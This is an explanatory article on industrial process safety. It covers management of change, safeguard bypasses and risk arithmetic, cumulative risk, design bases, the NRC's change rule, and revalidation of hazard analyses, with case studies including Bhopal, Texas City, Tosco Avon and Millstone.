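Suppose a cooling-water pump breaks down, and the site hires a portable one for six weeks while it waits for parts. AIChE's *Use your Management of Change process for "temporary" changes!* (2012) says the hired pump needs the same analysis as a permanent one. The review should also settle how long the pump may stay, which precautions will make up for its weaknesses (perhaps hourly hose checks) and who is responsible for removing it. HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, a guide for inspectors of offshore installations, adds that temporary equipment should be on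 the maintenance and inspection schedule.

After six weeks, the owner either removes the pump or proposes keeping it. Keeping it requires a full review. AIChE recommends another MOC review for removing it, since removal is also a change.

AIChE describes a fire that destroyed a plant after staff made a change without a management-of-change (MOC) review. The filter at a pump's inlet kept plugging, so staff wanted to see the pressure in the control room. To save time, they used thin tubing to connect a pressure transmitter to the fitting for an existing gauge. The plugging problem was later solved, but nobody removed the transmitter. The pump's vibration shook the tubing and made the gauge on the end swing back and forth. After about three years the tubing ruptured, and liquid at 360°C escaped and caught fire. An expiry date on the change would have made somebody ask whether the plant still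 needed the transmitter.

### A bypass and its permit

A bypass, also called an override or inhibit, deliberately disables a safeguard, usually for maintenance or to keep a plant running. For example, a technician testing the high-level switch on a petrol tank may need to stop it from closing the pipeline valves.

The technician first applies for a permit that names the device, the reason and the time needed. Somebody assesses the risk and decides what will replace the switch in the meantime, such as a second person watching the level. A manager then authorises the bypass, and HSE expects a more senior signature for a safety-critical device. The control room operator logs the bypass and tells the next shift at handover. When the permitted time ends, the technician restores the switch and checks that it works, or asks for an extension, which needs its own assessment and authorisation.

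A bypass on one sensor removes one way of triggering a shutdown, whereas a bypass on the pipeline valve defeats every trip that relies on that valve. HSE expects operators to take special care with valve bypasses. Its inspectors also look for bypasses that technicians applied at remote panels without telling the control room, and for emergency-shutdown bypasses that last more than one shift.

If a safeguard will be out of action for longer, offshore companies use an operational risk assessment (ORA), a procedure for continuing to operate with a degraded safeguard and added precautions. NOPSEMA's *Operational Risk Assessment* (2025), guidance from Australia's offshore safety regulator, recommends that companies first consider shutting down the affected equipment, then an engineered substitute, then restrictions such as a ban on welding nearby, and, as a last resort, asking a person to do the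 safeguard's job. The regulator also warns against using an ORA to justify a decision managers have already made to keep running.

### The arithmetic

While a bypass is in place, the safeguard's PFD is 1. If a site bypasses the safeguard for a fraction *f* of the time, then:

effective PFD = f + (1 − f) × PFD

For a trip with a PFD of 0.01 and a bypass lasting 30 days a year, *f* is 30/365, or about 0.082:

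0.082 + 0.918 × 0.01 ≈ 0.09

The trip is now about nine times as likely to be unavailable when needed. In the first tank example, this one bypass would raise the overflow frequency from one in 10,000 years to about one in 1,100 years.

The more reliable a safeguard is, the less time it can be bypassed before its probability of failure on demand (PFD) doubles. A PFD of 0.01 doubles after nearly four days of bypass a year, but a PFD of 0.001 doubles after less than nine hours.

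Precautions during the bypass can restore much of the lost protection. If a dedicated watcher would catch nine out of ten overfills during that time, the effective PFD falls to 0.082 × 0.1 + 0.918 × 0.01, or about 0.017. If the watcher is called away to other work, the PFD returns to 0.09.

The formula assumes that the plant is equally likely to need the safeguard at any time. A bypass during start-up, when conditions are changing quickly, adds more risk than calculated, while a bypass on a tank that nobody is filling adds very little.

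### Why the end date slips

With its automatic shut-off bypassed, the tank in that example would overflow 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year, or about once in 5,200 weeks. A manager asked to extend the bypass by a week must weigh a 1 in 5,200 chance of an overflow against the cost of stopping deliveries, and will probably agree. A year of weekly extensions brings the chance to about 1 in 100, though nobody approved a risk of that size. Goff and colleagues summarise a similar point that the sociologist Andrew Hopkins made about Texas City, that a few more hours with a failed safeguard make little difference to the risk, but it is hard to know how long the failure will last.

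A week without an overflow is weak evidence that the bypass is safe, because even with the shut-off bypassed, the tank has about a 99% chance of getting through a year without one. Yet each quiet week also seems to support extending the bypass again, much as each safe shuttle landing made foam strikes seem acceptable.

NOPSEMA generally discourages companies from renewing an ORA and moving the repair date, which it calls "re-setting the clock". If a company extends one, the reviewer should assess the whole period since the safeguard failed, because an extra week on its own will nearly always look acceptable.

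### What inspectors found offshore

HSE's Key Programme 3 (KP3), the predecessor of KP4, ran from 2004 to 2007 and covered nearly 100 offshore installations, about 40% of the total. According to UKOPA (2025), an association of British pipeline operators, inspectors found problems with how companies assessed postponed maintenance and cleared their backlogs.

A photograph from KP3, which Goff and colleagues reproduce, shows a scaffolding pole directly in front of a deluge nozzle. The nozzle was meant to spray water on a pressure vessel in a fire, but the pole stopped it from protecting the vessel. Scaffolding on ageing platforms can become semi-permanent, so such obstructions can last a long time. They would also be easy to miss, because the people who put up scaffolding don't think of it as bypassing a safeguard and so might not record it as one, and water would still come out of the nozzle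 in a test.

KP4, which involved 33 inspections according to Cooper and Brooker, found that ORAs could stay in force for extended periods. Goff and Holroyd note that several ORAs on the same equipment make the consequences harder to assess. Goff and colleagues recorded the reasons people from the industry gave for long-running ORAs at workshops after KP4: spare parts or skilled staff were unavailable, or the repair no longer seemed urgent once a temporary fix was in place. Some companies used ORAs to manage a maintenance backlog, or instead of repairing obsolete equipment.

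The overlap between ORAs can matter more than their length. Suppose a tank has two independent trips, each with a PFD of 0.01, and the site bypasses each for 30 days a year. If the two periods never overlap, the chance that both trips are unavailable when needed is about 0.0017. If the site bypasses both during the same 30 days, the chance is about 0.082, nearly 50 times higher. Each trip's own effective PFD is 0.09 in both cases, so reviewing the bypasses separately would not reveal the difference. This mistake is easy to make because maintenance planners have good reasons to do both jobs at once.

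In *Revealing weak signals of potential major accidents in the North Sea* (2023), safety consultants Jamieson and Yasinskiy analysed 147 letters that HSE sent to 56 companies after offshore inspections, and counted 1,062 failures to comply. One recurring problem was that companies set the validity of an ORA by how long the repair would take instead of by the risk, so if a part took nine months to arrive, the ORA was valid for nine months. Some companies did not carry out the precautions that their ORAs relied on. In the example above, they would have had an effective PFD of 0.09 while their files implied 0.017. Some had no criteria for deciding when to assess several ORAs together.

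The letters probably make the industry look worse than it is, because HSE inspects poor performers more often and in greater depth. Jamieson and Yasinskiy also do not report how often each problem occurred. For example, they mention many overdue work orders on safety-critical equipment that nobody had risk-assessed, but give no number. However, the problems closely resemble those from KP4. HSM's *Offshore industry benefits from HSE inspection programme* also reports that another HSE programme found cumulative risk was still a challenge for offshore companies.

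### Bhopal, 1984

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a storage tank at Union Carbide India's pesticide plant in Bhopal. It reacted with methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, and about 40 tonnes escaped over the city. The state government later put the immediate deaths at about 3,800, and other estimates of the total death toll are several times higher.

The plant had several safeguards against such a release. A refrigeration system was meant to keep the liquid cold enough to slow any reaction, but the company had shut it down months earlier. The liquid was then routinely warmer than the setting of the high-temperature alarm, so the alarm no longer gave a useful warning. A scrubber meant to neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda was on standby. The flare meant to burn the gas was disconnected because a corroded section of pipe needed replacing.

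The danger came from the tonnes of liquid methyl isocyanate still stored in the tank. Leaving the scrubber on standby and the flare disconnected may have seemed reasonable because the plant had stopped making the chemical some weeks before.

How the water got in is still disputed. Union Carbide, the American parent company, has long maintained that a disgruntled worker put it there deliberately. Others believe it came from workers washing out nearby pipes without first fitting a plate to block the way to the tank. People also disagree about how much the safeguards would have helped. The scrubber and the flare were designed for much smaller releases, so they might have been overwhelmed even in working order. Refrigeration would probably have helped more, because it would have slowed the reaction and given the operators more time.

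### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation column while starting up a unit. The column's high-level alarm did not sound (Olusanya, Adeyemi and Olusanya, 2021, *Evaluation, Visualization and Monitoring of Cumulative Risk Exposure*). Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare, and a vehicle left running ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. According to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, all of the dead were in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum that released the liquid.

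The trailers were for maintenance workers on a different unit nearby. The refinery had put trailers in that area during maintenance shutdowns for 30 years. An expiry date on each trailer would not have ended this practice, because a trailer could leave on time and another could take its place at the next shutdown.

BP assessed the risk to trailers within 350 feet of hazardous equipment case by case. Goff and colleagues attribute the flaws in the assessment for these trailers partly to the assessors' lack of competence and partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Trailers had been in the same place for 30 years, so the assessors had little reason to expect to find the location unsafe.

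The unit had released vapour clouds at least six times in the previous ten years, which should have raised doubts about putting a trailer there. At that rate, a trailer that stood there for two months had about a 1 in 10 chance of being present during a release. Most releases might not ignite, but this is still a high risk for a place where people work.

The 350-foot distance was also too short. *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005) reported that the explosion heavily damaged a trailer 600 feet away. A reviewer who applied the limit strictly would have moved the nearest trailers, but could still have approved sites within reach of the blast. BP later adopted a policy of removing trailers from hazardous process areas. According to CSB, the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, had moved its contractors' trailers out in the early 2000s, and from 2013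 it required blast-resistant trailers during maintenance shutdowns.

### Limits, registers and caps

A time limit works best if it takes effect automatically. When an operator silences, or "shelves", a nuisance alarm, the control system can restore it after a set period, such as HSE's example of 15 minutes. The alarm then stays off only if somebody shelves it again, so nobody has to remember to restore it, as they would with a safeguard bypassed under a paper permit. Automatically restoring a trip would be riskier, because it might shut down the plant while a technician was still working on it, so a reminder to a manager may be better. For temporary equipment, HSE mentions six months as a limit that a company might set, and inspectors should be concerned if the equipment is still there afterwards and nobody has proposed a longer-term change.

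A site needs a register of everything currently degraded to see overlaps. NOPSEMA wants managers on the platform and ashore to be able to see every open ORA, grouped by safeguard or by area of the plant. A team preparing a new ORA should check whether an earlier one relies on the safeguard that has just failed. This would catch the problem in the earlier example, where two proposals each relied on the safeguard that the other weakened. The team should also check that the crew can carry out all the added precautions at once, since five ORAs may all assume that the same operator is free to watch something.

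An ORA register alone is too narrow. The *Cumulative Risk Guidelines* from OEUK, the British offshore industry body, also count maintenance backlogs and poorly planned changes as deviations that need managing. Olusanya and colleagues describe the guidelines' method, in which a team lists the deviations, groups those that could interact, assesses each group and decides whether the combined risk is acceptable. They warn that people often expect this process to be complex and slow, and so accept a risk they do not fully understand. They are promoting their own software for the job, but they also report that HSE calls the overall assessment challenging and asks companies to have at least some system for it.

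Australian law goes further than the American rules on MOC by covering accumulated risk directly. An operator must revise its safety case after "a series of increases in the level of risk" that are significant in total. NOPSEMA says this will typically include the loss of a safeguard that the operator does not intend to restore within a reasonably short time.

Neither HSE's requirements for bypasses nor NOPSEMA's guidance on ORAs limits how many a site may have at once. NOPSEMA asks operators to track the number of open ORAs and keep it low, but accepts that it may not correspond directly to risk. Ten bypasses on ten unrelated hazards may be safer than two on the same tank. A more useful cap would limit how many safeguards against the same accident can be out of action together. To apply it, the register would have to group safeguards by the accident they protect against. With a limit of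 one, the managers at Bhopal would have had to restore most of the tank's safeguards or empty it.

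## The design basis, and operation that moves beyond it

A safeguard that works as intended can still stop protecting a plant if the plant now runs under conditions its designers never considered. A register of bypassed safeguards would not show this, because the safeguard is still in action. The relief valve on the Nimrod, for example, opened as intended, but the aircraft had begun to refuel in the air, which the designers had not considered. To notice this kind of failure, a reviewer has to know which conditions the designers had in mind.

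### Targets, limits and the reasons for them

The design basis is the documented set of conditions, functions and limits that engineers used to design a system and choose its safeguards. The operating envelope is the range of conditions, such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, within which a site considers operation safe. Normal operating targets usually lie well inside the envelope, and sites choose them mainly for output, cost and product quality.

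Suppose a heated vessel boils off the lighter part of an oil feed. A relief valve stops the vessel from bursting if somebody closes the vapour outlet by mistake. The figures in this example are invented.

| Kind of value | Example | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating target | 80 tonnes of feed an hour | The plant makes more product than planned |
| Integrity operating window | The pipes lose no more than 0.6 mm of metal a year | Equipment wears out sooner than inspectors expect |
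| Operating envelope | No more than 100 tonnes of feed an hour | Nobody has shown that the safeguards would cope |
| Design basis | The relief valve can release 20 tonnes of vapour an hour, which is what 100 tonnes of feed gives off if a fifth of it boils | The vessel may burst if the outlet closes |

OSHA's standard requires employers to compile much of this as written "process safety information". This includes safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, an evaluation of what happens outside those limits, and the design basis of the relief system. For other safety systems, such as automatic trips, the standard requires information but does not mention the design basis. A site could therefore comply by listing its trips and their settings, without recording why the designers chose those settings.

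The American Petroleum Institute, which writes technical standards for the oil industry, covers integrity operating windows in its recommended practice RP 584. An integrity operating window is a set of limits on conditions that can damage equipment if they persist for a certain time. RP 584 sorts the limits by urgency. Operators must respond quickly when conditions pass a critical limit, but have longer to correct them when they pass a standard limit. Engineers use informational limits to follow slow trends.

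American nuclear regulations contain the most exact definition of a design basis. Under 10 CFR 50.2, design bases identify both the specific functions that equipment must perform and the values or ranges that engineers chose as "reference bounds for design".

### How an envelope creeps

The envelope for the invented vessel limits the feed because operators can control the feed, but the relief valve has to discharge vapour. The designers converted between the two by assuming that a fifth of the feed would boil.

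The site now makes two changes. It raises the feed from 80 to 95 tonnes an hour, and its buyers switch to a lighter oil, of which 24% boils instead of 20%. The vapour that the valve might have to release, in tonnes an hour, is:

higher feed only: 95 × 0.20 = 19

lighter oil only: 80 × 0.24 = 19.2

both: 95 × 0.24 = 22.8

Either change alone is acceptable, but together they leave the valve about 14% too small. The feed is still below its limit of 100, and the lighter oil meets the purchasing specification, which allows up to 25% because chemists wrote it for product quality. Every figure that anyone checks is within its limit, and the operators' screens do not show the assumption that has changed.

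Longer runs between shutdowns can also take a plant beyond its design basis. A pipe that loses 0.5 mm of metal a year stays within its window of 0.6 mm a year. But if the designers allowed for a loss of 2.5 mm between inspections, and the site extends its runs from four years to six, the pipe uses up the allowance a year before the next inspection. Technicians can test some trips only when the plant is shut down, and the same extension raises their average PFD by about half.

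Sites often move an alarm setting to stop nuisance alarms. Suppose the level in a tank can rise by 1% a minute, with the alarm at 80% and the trip at 90%. Moving the alarm to 85% keeps it below the trip but cuts the operator's time to respond from ten minutes to five. If the operator needs eight minutes to reach and close a valve, the alarm no longer works as a safeguard.

Equipment can also exceed its design basis through use alone. A vessel designed for 1,000 cycles of heating and cooling will last 25 years at 40 cycles a year but less than seven at 150, even if no single cycle exceeds a temperature or pressure limit. Operators at the refinery that had a fire in 2000 put its pipework through this kind of repeated cycling when they tried to start a unit 19 times in 11 weeks before the fire.

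Designers usually leave some spare capacity, so most moves inside the envelope are harmless. Reviewing every move therefore makes less sense than recording the assumptions behind each limit and starting a review when one of those assumptions changes. At the vessel, a switch to a lighter oil would call for a review even if the feed rate stayed the same.

### Tosco Avon, 1999

On 23 February 1999, a fire killed four workers and seriously injured a fifth at Tosco's Avon refinery in Martinez, California. They were replacing a corroded pipe on a fractionator, a 150-foot tower that separates heated crude oil into its components.

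Before crude oil reached the tower, it passed through a desalter, a vessel that removes salt, water and solids. According to CSB's *Tosco Avon Refinery Fire*, the refinery routinely processed more crude with a high water content than the desalter could handle. Water and substances such as ammonium chloride carried over into the tower, where they corroded the pipes and valves.

Operators also ran the unit for long periods with a bypass valve partly open. "Bypass" here means that the valve sits on a pipe leading around a control valve, not that it disables a safeguard. Holmstrom, Selk and colleagues (2001) explain in *Refinery Fire Incident* that the flow and the corrosive material wore away the valve's sealing surfaces, so it leaked even when closed.

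On 10 February, workers found a pinhole leak 112 feet up, in a pipe carrying naphtha, a liquid similar to petrol. They closed four valves to isolate the pipe and kept the unit running. Over the next 13 days the leak came back three times, and a vessel downstream filled up seven times, a sign that a valve was letting naphtha through. Attempts to drain the pipe failed because it was plugged. The unit's operator argued for a shutdown, but a maintenance supervisor decided to replace the pipe with the unit running. The refinery had classified the job as low-risk maintenance, and nobody reconsidered that classification when the valves leaked.

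On the day of the fire, the pipe still held about 90 gallons of naphtha. Workers cut through it near the top and began a second cut 26 feet lower, which they resealed when naphtha oozed out. They then opened a joint further down and drained the liquid into a vacuum truck, using plastic sheeting and a bucket. After about half an hour, pressure from the running unit blew naphtha out of the open end above them. Naphtha ignites by itself at 450°F, and the surface of the tower was hotter than 500°F.

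The corrosion that caused the leak had also ruined the valve that should have isolated the pipe, so the pipe and its protection did not fail independently. An engineer who considered only the pipe would have expected a leak and an ordinary repair.

Tosco did not carry out an MOC review of the overloaded desalter, the wet crude or the valve position. Memos and incident reports showed that managers knew about the operating problems and the faster corrosion, but they did not correct them in time. The desalter was running beyond its stated design limits, so this was a plainer failure than the one at the invented vessel, where every reading was within limits. The valve is closer to that example, because having it partly open for an hour would probably have done little harm, and the danger came from leaving it that way.

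How much a review would have helped is debatable. CSB counted the missing reviews as a contributing cause, and identified the root causes as the lack of control over hazardous repairs and the company's failure to detect and correct unsafe practices. In CSB's *Federal Investigation of Tosco Refinery Fire Finds Flawed Management Supervision* (2001), board member Irv Rosenthal said the whole unit should have been shut down, which would have let workers drain the pipe safely. So the four men could have survived the job even with a badly corroded pipe. But without the corrosion there would have been no emergency repair, and the valve would have had a better chance of closing.

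CSB recommended that the refinery use MOC when it changes the composition of its feed, raises throughput or diverts flow through a manual bypass valve for a prolonged period. But crude oil varies from one delivery to the next, and a refinery cannot hold a review for each. With a limit on water content and a maximum time for the valve to stay open, the operators would have known when to ask for a review. RP 584, which recommends such limits, did not appear until 2014.

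### What a nuclear plant may change without asking

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a stricter rule for changes, 10 CFR 50.59, which dates from 1962. Its baseline is the final safety analysis report, in which the company running a plant describes the equipment and shows that it can withstand certain accidents. The company may make a change without prior approval only if the change needs no amendment to the technical specifications, the operating limits attached to the licence, and passes eight tests. Under the current text in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the company must apply for approval if the change would:

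1. increase the frequency of an accident in the report by more than a minimal amount;
2. do the same to the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
3. do the same to the consequences of an accident in the report;
4. do the same to the consequences of a malfunction;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result;
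7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel; or
8. depart from the method of calculation that the report uses.

"Consequences" here means radiation doses. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), which introduced the eight tests, treats a change that breaks a specific commitment to keep safeguards redundant, different in kind or separate as causing more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of malfunction. If a chemical plant had made such a commitment for its alarm and its trip, a similar rule would catch the engineer's decision to wire both to one sensor, even if every PFD stayed the same. The eighth test prevents a company from switching to a more favourable calculation and using the lower calculated dose to justify a change to the plant.

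The company must keep a written evaluation of each change it makes under the rule, and report to the NRC at least every 24 months. It must keep records of changes to the plant itself until the licence ends. A reviewer can therefore find the earlier changes, which is often difficult at a chemical plant.

Reviewers compare a proposal with the report as updated, including the results of evaluations completed since the last published update, so the baseline changes as the plant does. Each increase in a long series can then look small, as with the terminal's filling rate, which makes the NRC's definition of "minimal" important.

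### Ten percent of the remaining margin

Before 1999, a company needed approval for any change that "may" increase the probability or consequences of an accident. The NRC decided that reading this strictly burdened the industry with no clear safety benefit, and that its limits were conservative enough to allow small increases. For doses, it defined a minimal increase as no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. The resulting dose must also stay within any lower guideline value in the Standard Review Plan, the NRC's manual for reviewing plants.

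In one NRC example, workers drop or damage fuel, and the calculated thyroid dose at the site boundary is 25 rem. The limit is 300 rem, which leaves a gap of 275, and a single change may add at most a tenth of that gap, or 27.5 rem, without approval. An increase to 65 rem therefore needs approval, even though 65 is below the guideline value of 75. In another example, the dose to control room staff rises from 4 rem to 4.5 against a limit of 5. That increase also needs approval, because the gap is only 1 rem and a change may add at most 0.1.

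The permitted steps shrink as the dose approaches the limit. This makes the rule safer than the earlier one that allowed any rise of up to 30% above the present level, because a series of steps can never cross the limit. But the steps still add up. If ten changes in a row each use the full allowance, the share of the original margin that remains is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

For an accident that starts at 25 rem and has no guideline value, ten such changes would raise the dose to about 204 rem, eight times the original figure, without prior approval for any of them. If the guideline value of 75 rem applies, the second change would reach it. The fixed guideline value limits accumulation more than the 10% rule does.

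The NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote that the choice of 10% lacked sufficient justification and asked how the NRC would prevent frequent use from eroding margins. It raised these objections in a letter, *Proposed Final Rule* (1999), five months before the NRC issued the rule. Some members thought the guideline values gave enough protection, and others thought the concern was "overwrought". Graham Wallis, a member who added separate comments, pointed out that repeated cuts of any percentage eventually reduce a margin to practically nothing. Wallis suggested that the NRC might as well admit that the rule allowed plants to approach their limits at a manageable rate. Engineers had left the margins because their predictions were uncertain, and Wallis knew of no argument that the uncertainty had since fallen.

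The NRC kept the 10 percent figure. In November 2000 it endorsed NEI 96-07, guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, as a way to comply with the rule. A draft appendix for new plants (NEI, 2011) uses the same test for doses, 10 percent of the difference between the current value and the limit.

The tests for frequency and likelihood are looser, because the NRC did not require companies to calculate either. Wallis quoted a proposal from NEI to allow increases of up to 10% in the estimated frequency of an accident. Successive 10% increases would grow instead of shrinking, and ten of them would multiply the frequency by about 2.6. In its explanation of the final rule, the NRC requires an accident to stay within its original frequency class, such as events not expected during the life of the plant, but concedes that the classes may be broad.

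Companies at the time raised another drawback of a moving baseline. Suppose a plant improves its filters and cuts a calculated dose from 50 rem to 25, then proposes a change that would bring the dose to 60. The increase is 35 rem, so the change needs approval. If the plant had never improved the filters, the same final dose would have been an increase of 10 rem, and the company could have gone ahead without approval. So a company that expects to need the margin later has some reason to put off the improvement.

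### Counting the total risk

For changes that do need approval, companies can use the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, which applies to the plant's overall risk. The main measure is core damage frequency, the estimated number of times a year that an accident would severely damage the reactor's fuel. Under the guide, an increase below 1 in a million per year counts as very small. An increase from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 counts as small, and the NRC will consider it if the plant's total is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000. The NRC would not normally accept a larger increase. The thresholds for large early releases of radioactivity are similar but ten times stricter.

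The guide also calls for tracking the cumulative impact of changes, even very small ones. A similar method would have stopped the fourth change to the petrol tank.

Some companies wanted to use the guide's figures to decide what counted as minimal under 10 CFR 50.59. The NRC refused in 1999 because it had written the guide for changes that its own staff would review. The guide also covers severe accidents beyond the design basis, which the eight tests do not. So the changes that companies could make without prior outside approval had no numerical limit on total risk, unlike those the NRC reviewed.

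The NRC has since moved toward allowing such calculations. In June, it accepted a risk-based industry method as an alternative to the eight tests (NRC, 2026). Its proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let companies use calculated risk to show that an increase in frequency or likelihood is minimal. Companies with an acceptable programme for validating their models could also change their calculation methods without NRC review. Comments closed on 31 August (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The rule was evidently not yet final in late October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

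The first of these proposals could make accumulation easier to see, since numbers, unlike judgments such as "minimal", can be added up. The second would weaken the protection against favourable recalculation, to a degree that depends on the validation programmes. The industry has also become less keen on tracking margins separately. NEI's *Eliminate Formal Margin Management Programs* recommends, for efficiency, that plants drop their formal programmes for doing so.

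### Millstone

All of these tests compare a proposal with the safety analysis report, so they are of little use if the plant no longer matches that report. The best-known example of such a mismatch is Millstone, a three-reactor station in Connecticut.

During refuelling, staff at Millstone Unit 1 routinely moved the entire reactor core into the pool that stored used fuel. The plant's safety analysis had assumed that a normal refuelling would move only about a third of the core. Used fuel keeps giving off heat, so the pool's system had to cool about three times as much freshly removed fuel as the analysis assumed. Unloading the whole core makes some maintenance easier and can be safe if the cooling is adequate. But the plant's operation had differed from its analysis for years before George Galatis, an engineer at the company, challenged the practice in the early 1990s.

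The NRC then found wider differences between the station and its documents. By the spring of 1996 all three reactors were shut down, although no accident had occurred. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never did. In October 1996 the NRC asked every company running an American power reactor to explain how it kept its design basis information accurate and its plants consistent with that information.

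The rule had not been clear to everyone. In *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, Thompson (1997) told the commissioners that February that industry practice differed in places from what NRC staff expected. When the NRC later asked for comments on the new rule, one respondent wanted it to state that the tests applied only to "proposed" changes, not "de facto" ones. The refuelling practice at Millstone was arguably a de facto change, since the plant had come to work differently from its documents without anyone proposing a change that could be tested. However strict the change procedure is, the plant therefore also needs a separate check against its design basis.

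### What a usable design basis contains

A reviewer can use a design basis to detect creeping change if it is written down, sets limits, ties them to specific safeguards and is kept current. The design basis for the relief valve on the invented vessel needs only a few lines. The valve protects the vessel if somebody closes the vapour outlet. It can release 20 tonnes of vapour an hour, which is enough for 100 tonnes of feed an hour if no more than a fifth boils. The design basis also includes the date when an engineer last checked these figures against operating records.

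The assumptions in the design basis most need writing down, because the limits are usually already displayed on a screen. The people who chose a relief valve 30 years ago may remember why, but most of them have retired. A site that has lost the original calculations can reconstruct them, but its engineers have to avoid working backwards from how the plant runs today.

The bounds should be numbers where possible, and should include time and frequency as well as temperature and pressure. No one at Avon could have known from "suitable for crude oil" that the crude was too wet. A maximum pressure would not have helped with the bypass valve, because that valve needed a limit on how long it could stay partly open.

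Tying each bound to a safeguard lets a reviewer search in both directions. If someone proposes a lighter oil, the reviewer can find every relief valve whose size depends on how much of the feed boils. If someone proposes a smaller valve, the reviewer can find the feeds it has to handle. Without that link, the purchasing department and the valve engineer can each follow their own specifications, as they did in the example, and still end up with a valve that doesn't suit the feed.

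To keep the document current, staff have to amend it after each approved change, as both OSHA and the NRC require. Someone also has to compare it with what the plant is doing, which could have revealed Millstone's refuelling practice sooner. The amendments should not erase the original values, because later reviewers may need them. The fifth reviewer at the terminal needed to know what flow the designers set the alarm for and how many minutes they meant the operator to have.

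## Five-yearly revalidation of the hazard analysis

Under 29 CFR 1910.119(e)(6), American employers must have a team update and revalidate each process hazard analysis at least every five years so that it is "consistent with the current process". The team needs expertise in engineering and operations, and must include someone who knows that particular process and someone who knows the analysis method. The EPA's rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *68.67 Process hazard analysis*, sets the same five-year limit in almost the same words. Revalidation is the main occasion on which American law requires anyone to look at all the hazards of a process together.

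The rule requires an accurate study, but a team need not calculate anything, because OSHA requires only a qualitative evaluation of what happens when safeguards fail. A team that listed the petrol tank's safeguards without figures would find the same ones as before the four approved changes, even though overflows had become sixteen times as likely.

### What OSHA's letters add

OSHA (1992) explained in a published letter that an employer who revalidates early starts a new five-year period from that date. OSHA (2019) wrote in another that a long shutdown does not extend the period, so a hazard analysis completed on 1 January 2020 must be revalidated by 1 January 2025. If the plant holds no hazardous chemicals on that day, the employer can wait, but must revalidate before bringing any back.

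The team can revise the earlier study instead of starting a new one. Primatech's *FAQ Sheet* (2012), a consultancy's guide to the requirement, summarises a 1998 letter in which OSHA accepted this approach. OSHA still expects the employer to check that every modification went through MOC and appears in the study, that the plant's technical information is complete, and that staff have carried out the earlier recommendations. It also encourages the employer to inspect the plant itself.

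Five years can also be too long. According to Primatech, OSHA told Chevron in 1996 that "at least" every five years means some plants may need a revalidation sooner. Primatech suggests several reasons for revalidating early, including a large cumulative number of changes, a worsening trend in incidents and doubts about the previous study. The list appears to be Primatech's own, so employers don't have to follow it.

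OSHA decided against requiring a new process hazard analysis after every change because it expected management of change to protect the plant until the next revalidation. That is reasonable for a hazard that one review can reveal, but it does not work for two approved changes that are dangerous only together, because their reviews have already failed to catch the danger. If such pairs arise evenly over the five years, each waits an average of two and a half years for a team that might notice it, far longer than the two months that the bypass at Flixborough lasted.

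In Britain, operators of the larger COMAH sites must review their safety reports at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident or when new facts or technical knowledge justify it. They send the report to the Competent Authority for examination. American employers keep their hazard analyses on site, and a plant covered by OSHA's standard does not have to register, according to the OSHA directive adopted by Alaska's workplace safety agency, AKOSH (2024). Outside examination should help, but the examiner can assess only what the operator wrote.

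### Update, Redo and two variations

CCPS's *Guidelines for Revalidating a Process Hazard Analysis* (2023), the second edition of the industry's main handbook on the subject, describes two approaches. The team can amend the earlier study to reflect what has changed (an Update) or repeat the study (a Redo). A site can also combine the two, for instance by redoing the part of a unit that has changed most and updating the rest.

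*Best Practices for PHA Revalidations* (Bridges, Tew and Massello, 2018), written at a consultancy that carries out these studies and teaches a course on them, adds two variations. A Retrofit fills a gap in an otherwise sound study, such as a mode of operation that the team never examined. In the "evergreen" approach, staff amend the main study as the last step of every MOC, or once a month, and mark each amendment with the number of the change that caused it. The five-yearly team then checks that nobody missed a change and considers how the changes combine.

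The evergreen approach gives each MOC reviewer an up-to-date baseline, but the site still needs a fixed limit on total risk. Bridges and colleagues think only companies with mature systems and stable staff can manage it, because the same people have to lead both large and small studies.

### From the old study to the new one

The team leader begins by deciding whether the earlier study is good enough to build on. Bridges and colleagues offer a checklist of five questions:

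1. Did the leader have the right training and experience?
2. Did the team have a stable membership, including an operator with recent hands-on experience and an engineer who knew the process?
3. Was the method rigorous enough for so complex a process?
4. Was it a recognised method, such as HAZOP, or an equivalent?
5. Do the records show who took part, what information they used and what they found?

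One "no" usually points to a Redo, though the source allows that two may be a more sensible threshold. CCPS also has the leader check for logic errors and hazards the team failed to record, and consider how long it has been since the last Redo. The time matters because a site can update an earlier Update, and after four rounds the worksheets may still contain an assumption that nobody has questioned for 20 years.

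The next step is to collect records. Besides MOC files and incident reports, CCPS lists maintenance records, audit results and organisational changes that never went through MOC. These additional sources can reveal changes that have no MOC file, such as Buncefield's sticking gauge.

CCPS bases the choice between an Update and a Redo on whether the requirements have changed significantly, whether the earlier study is deficient, and whether there have been too many changes or too many surprises in operation. The number of changes is a rough guide at best, because a hundred changes spread across a large unit may matter less than four that all weaken the protection of one tank.

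In an Update session, the team matches each change to the section of the plant it affects. It checks whether the change alters the causes, consequences or safeguards on the old worksheet and, if so, amends the entry. For each incident, it checks whether the old study described that sequence of events and, if so, whether the safeguards worked. Bridges and colleagues say the meeting should stop if the operator or the process expert is away and no equally qualified person can step in.

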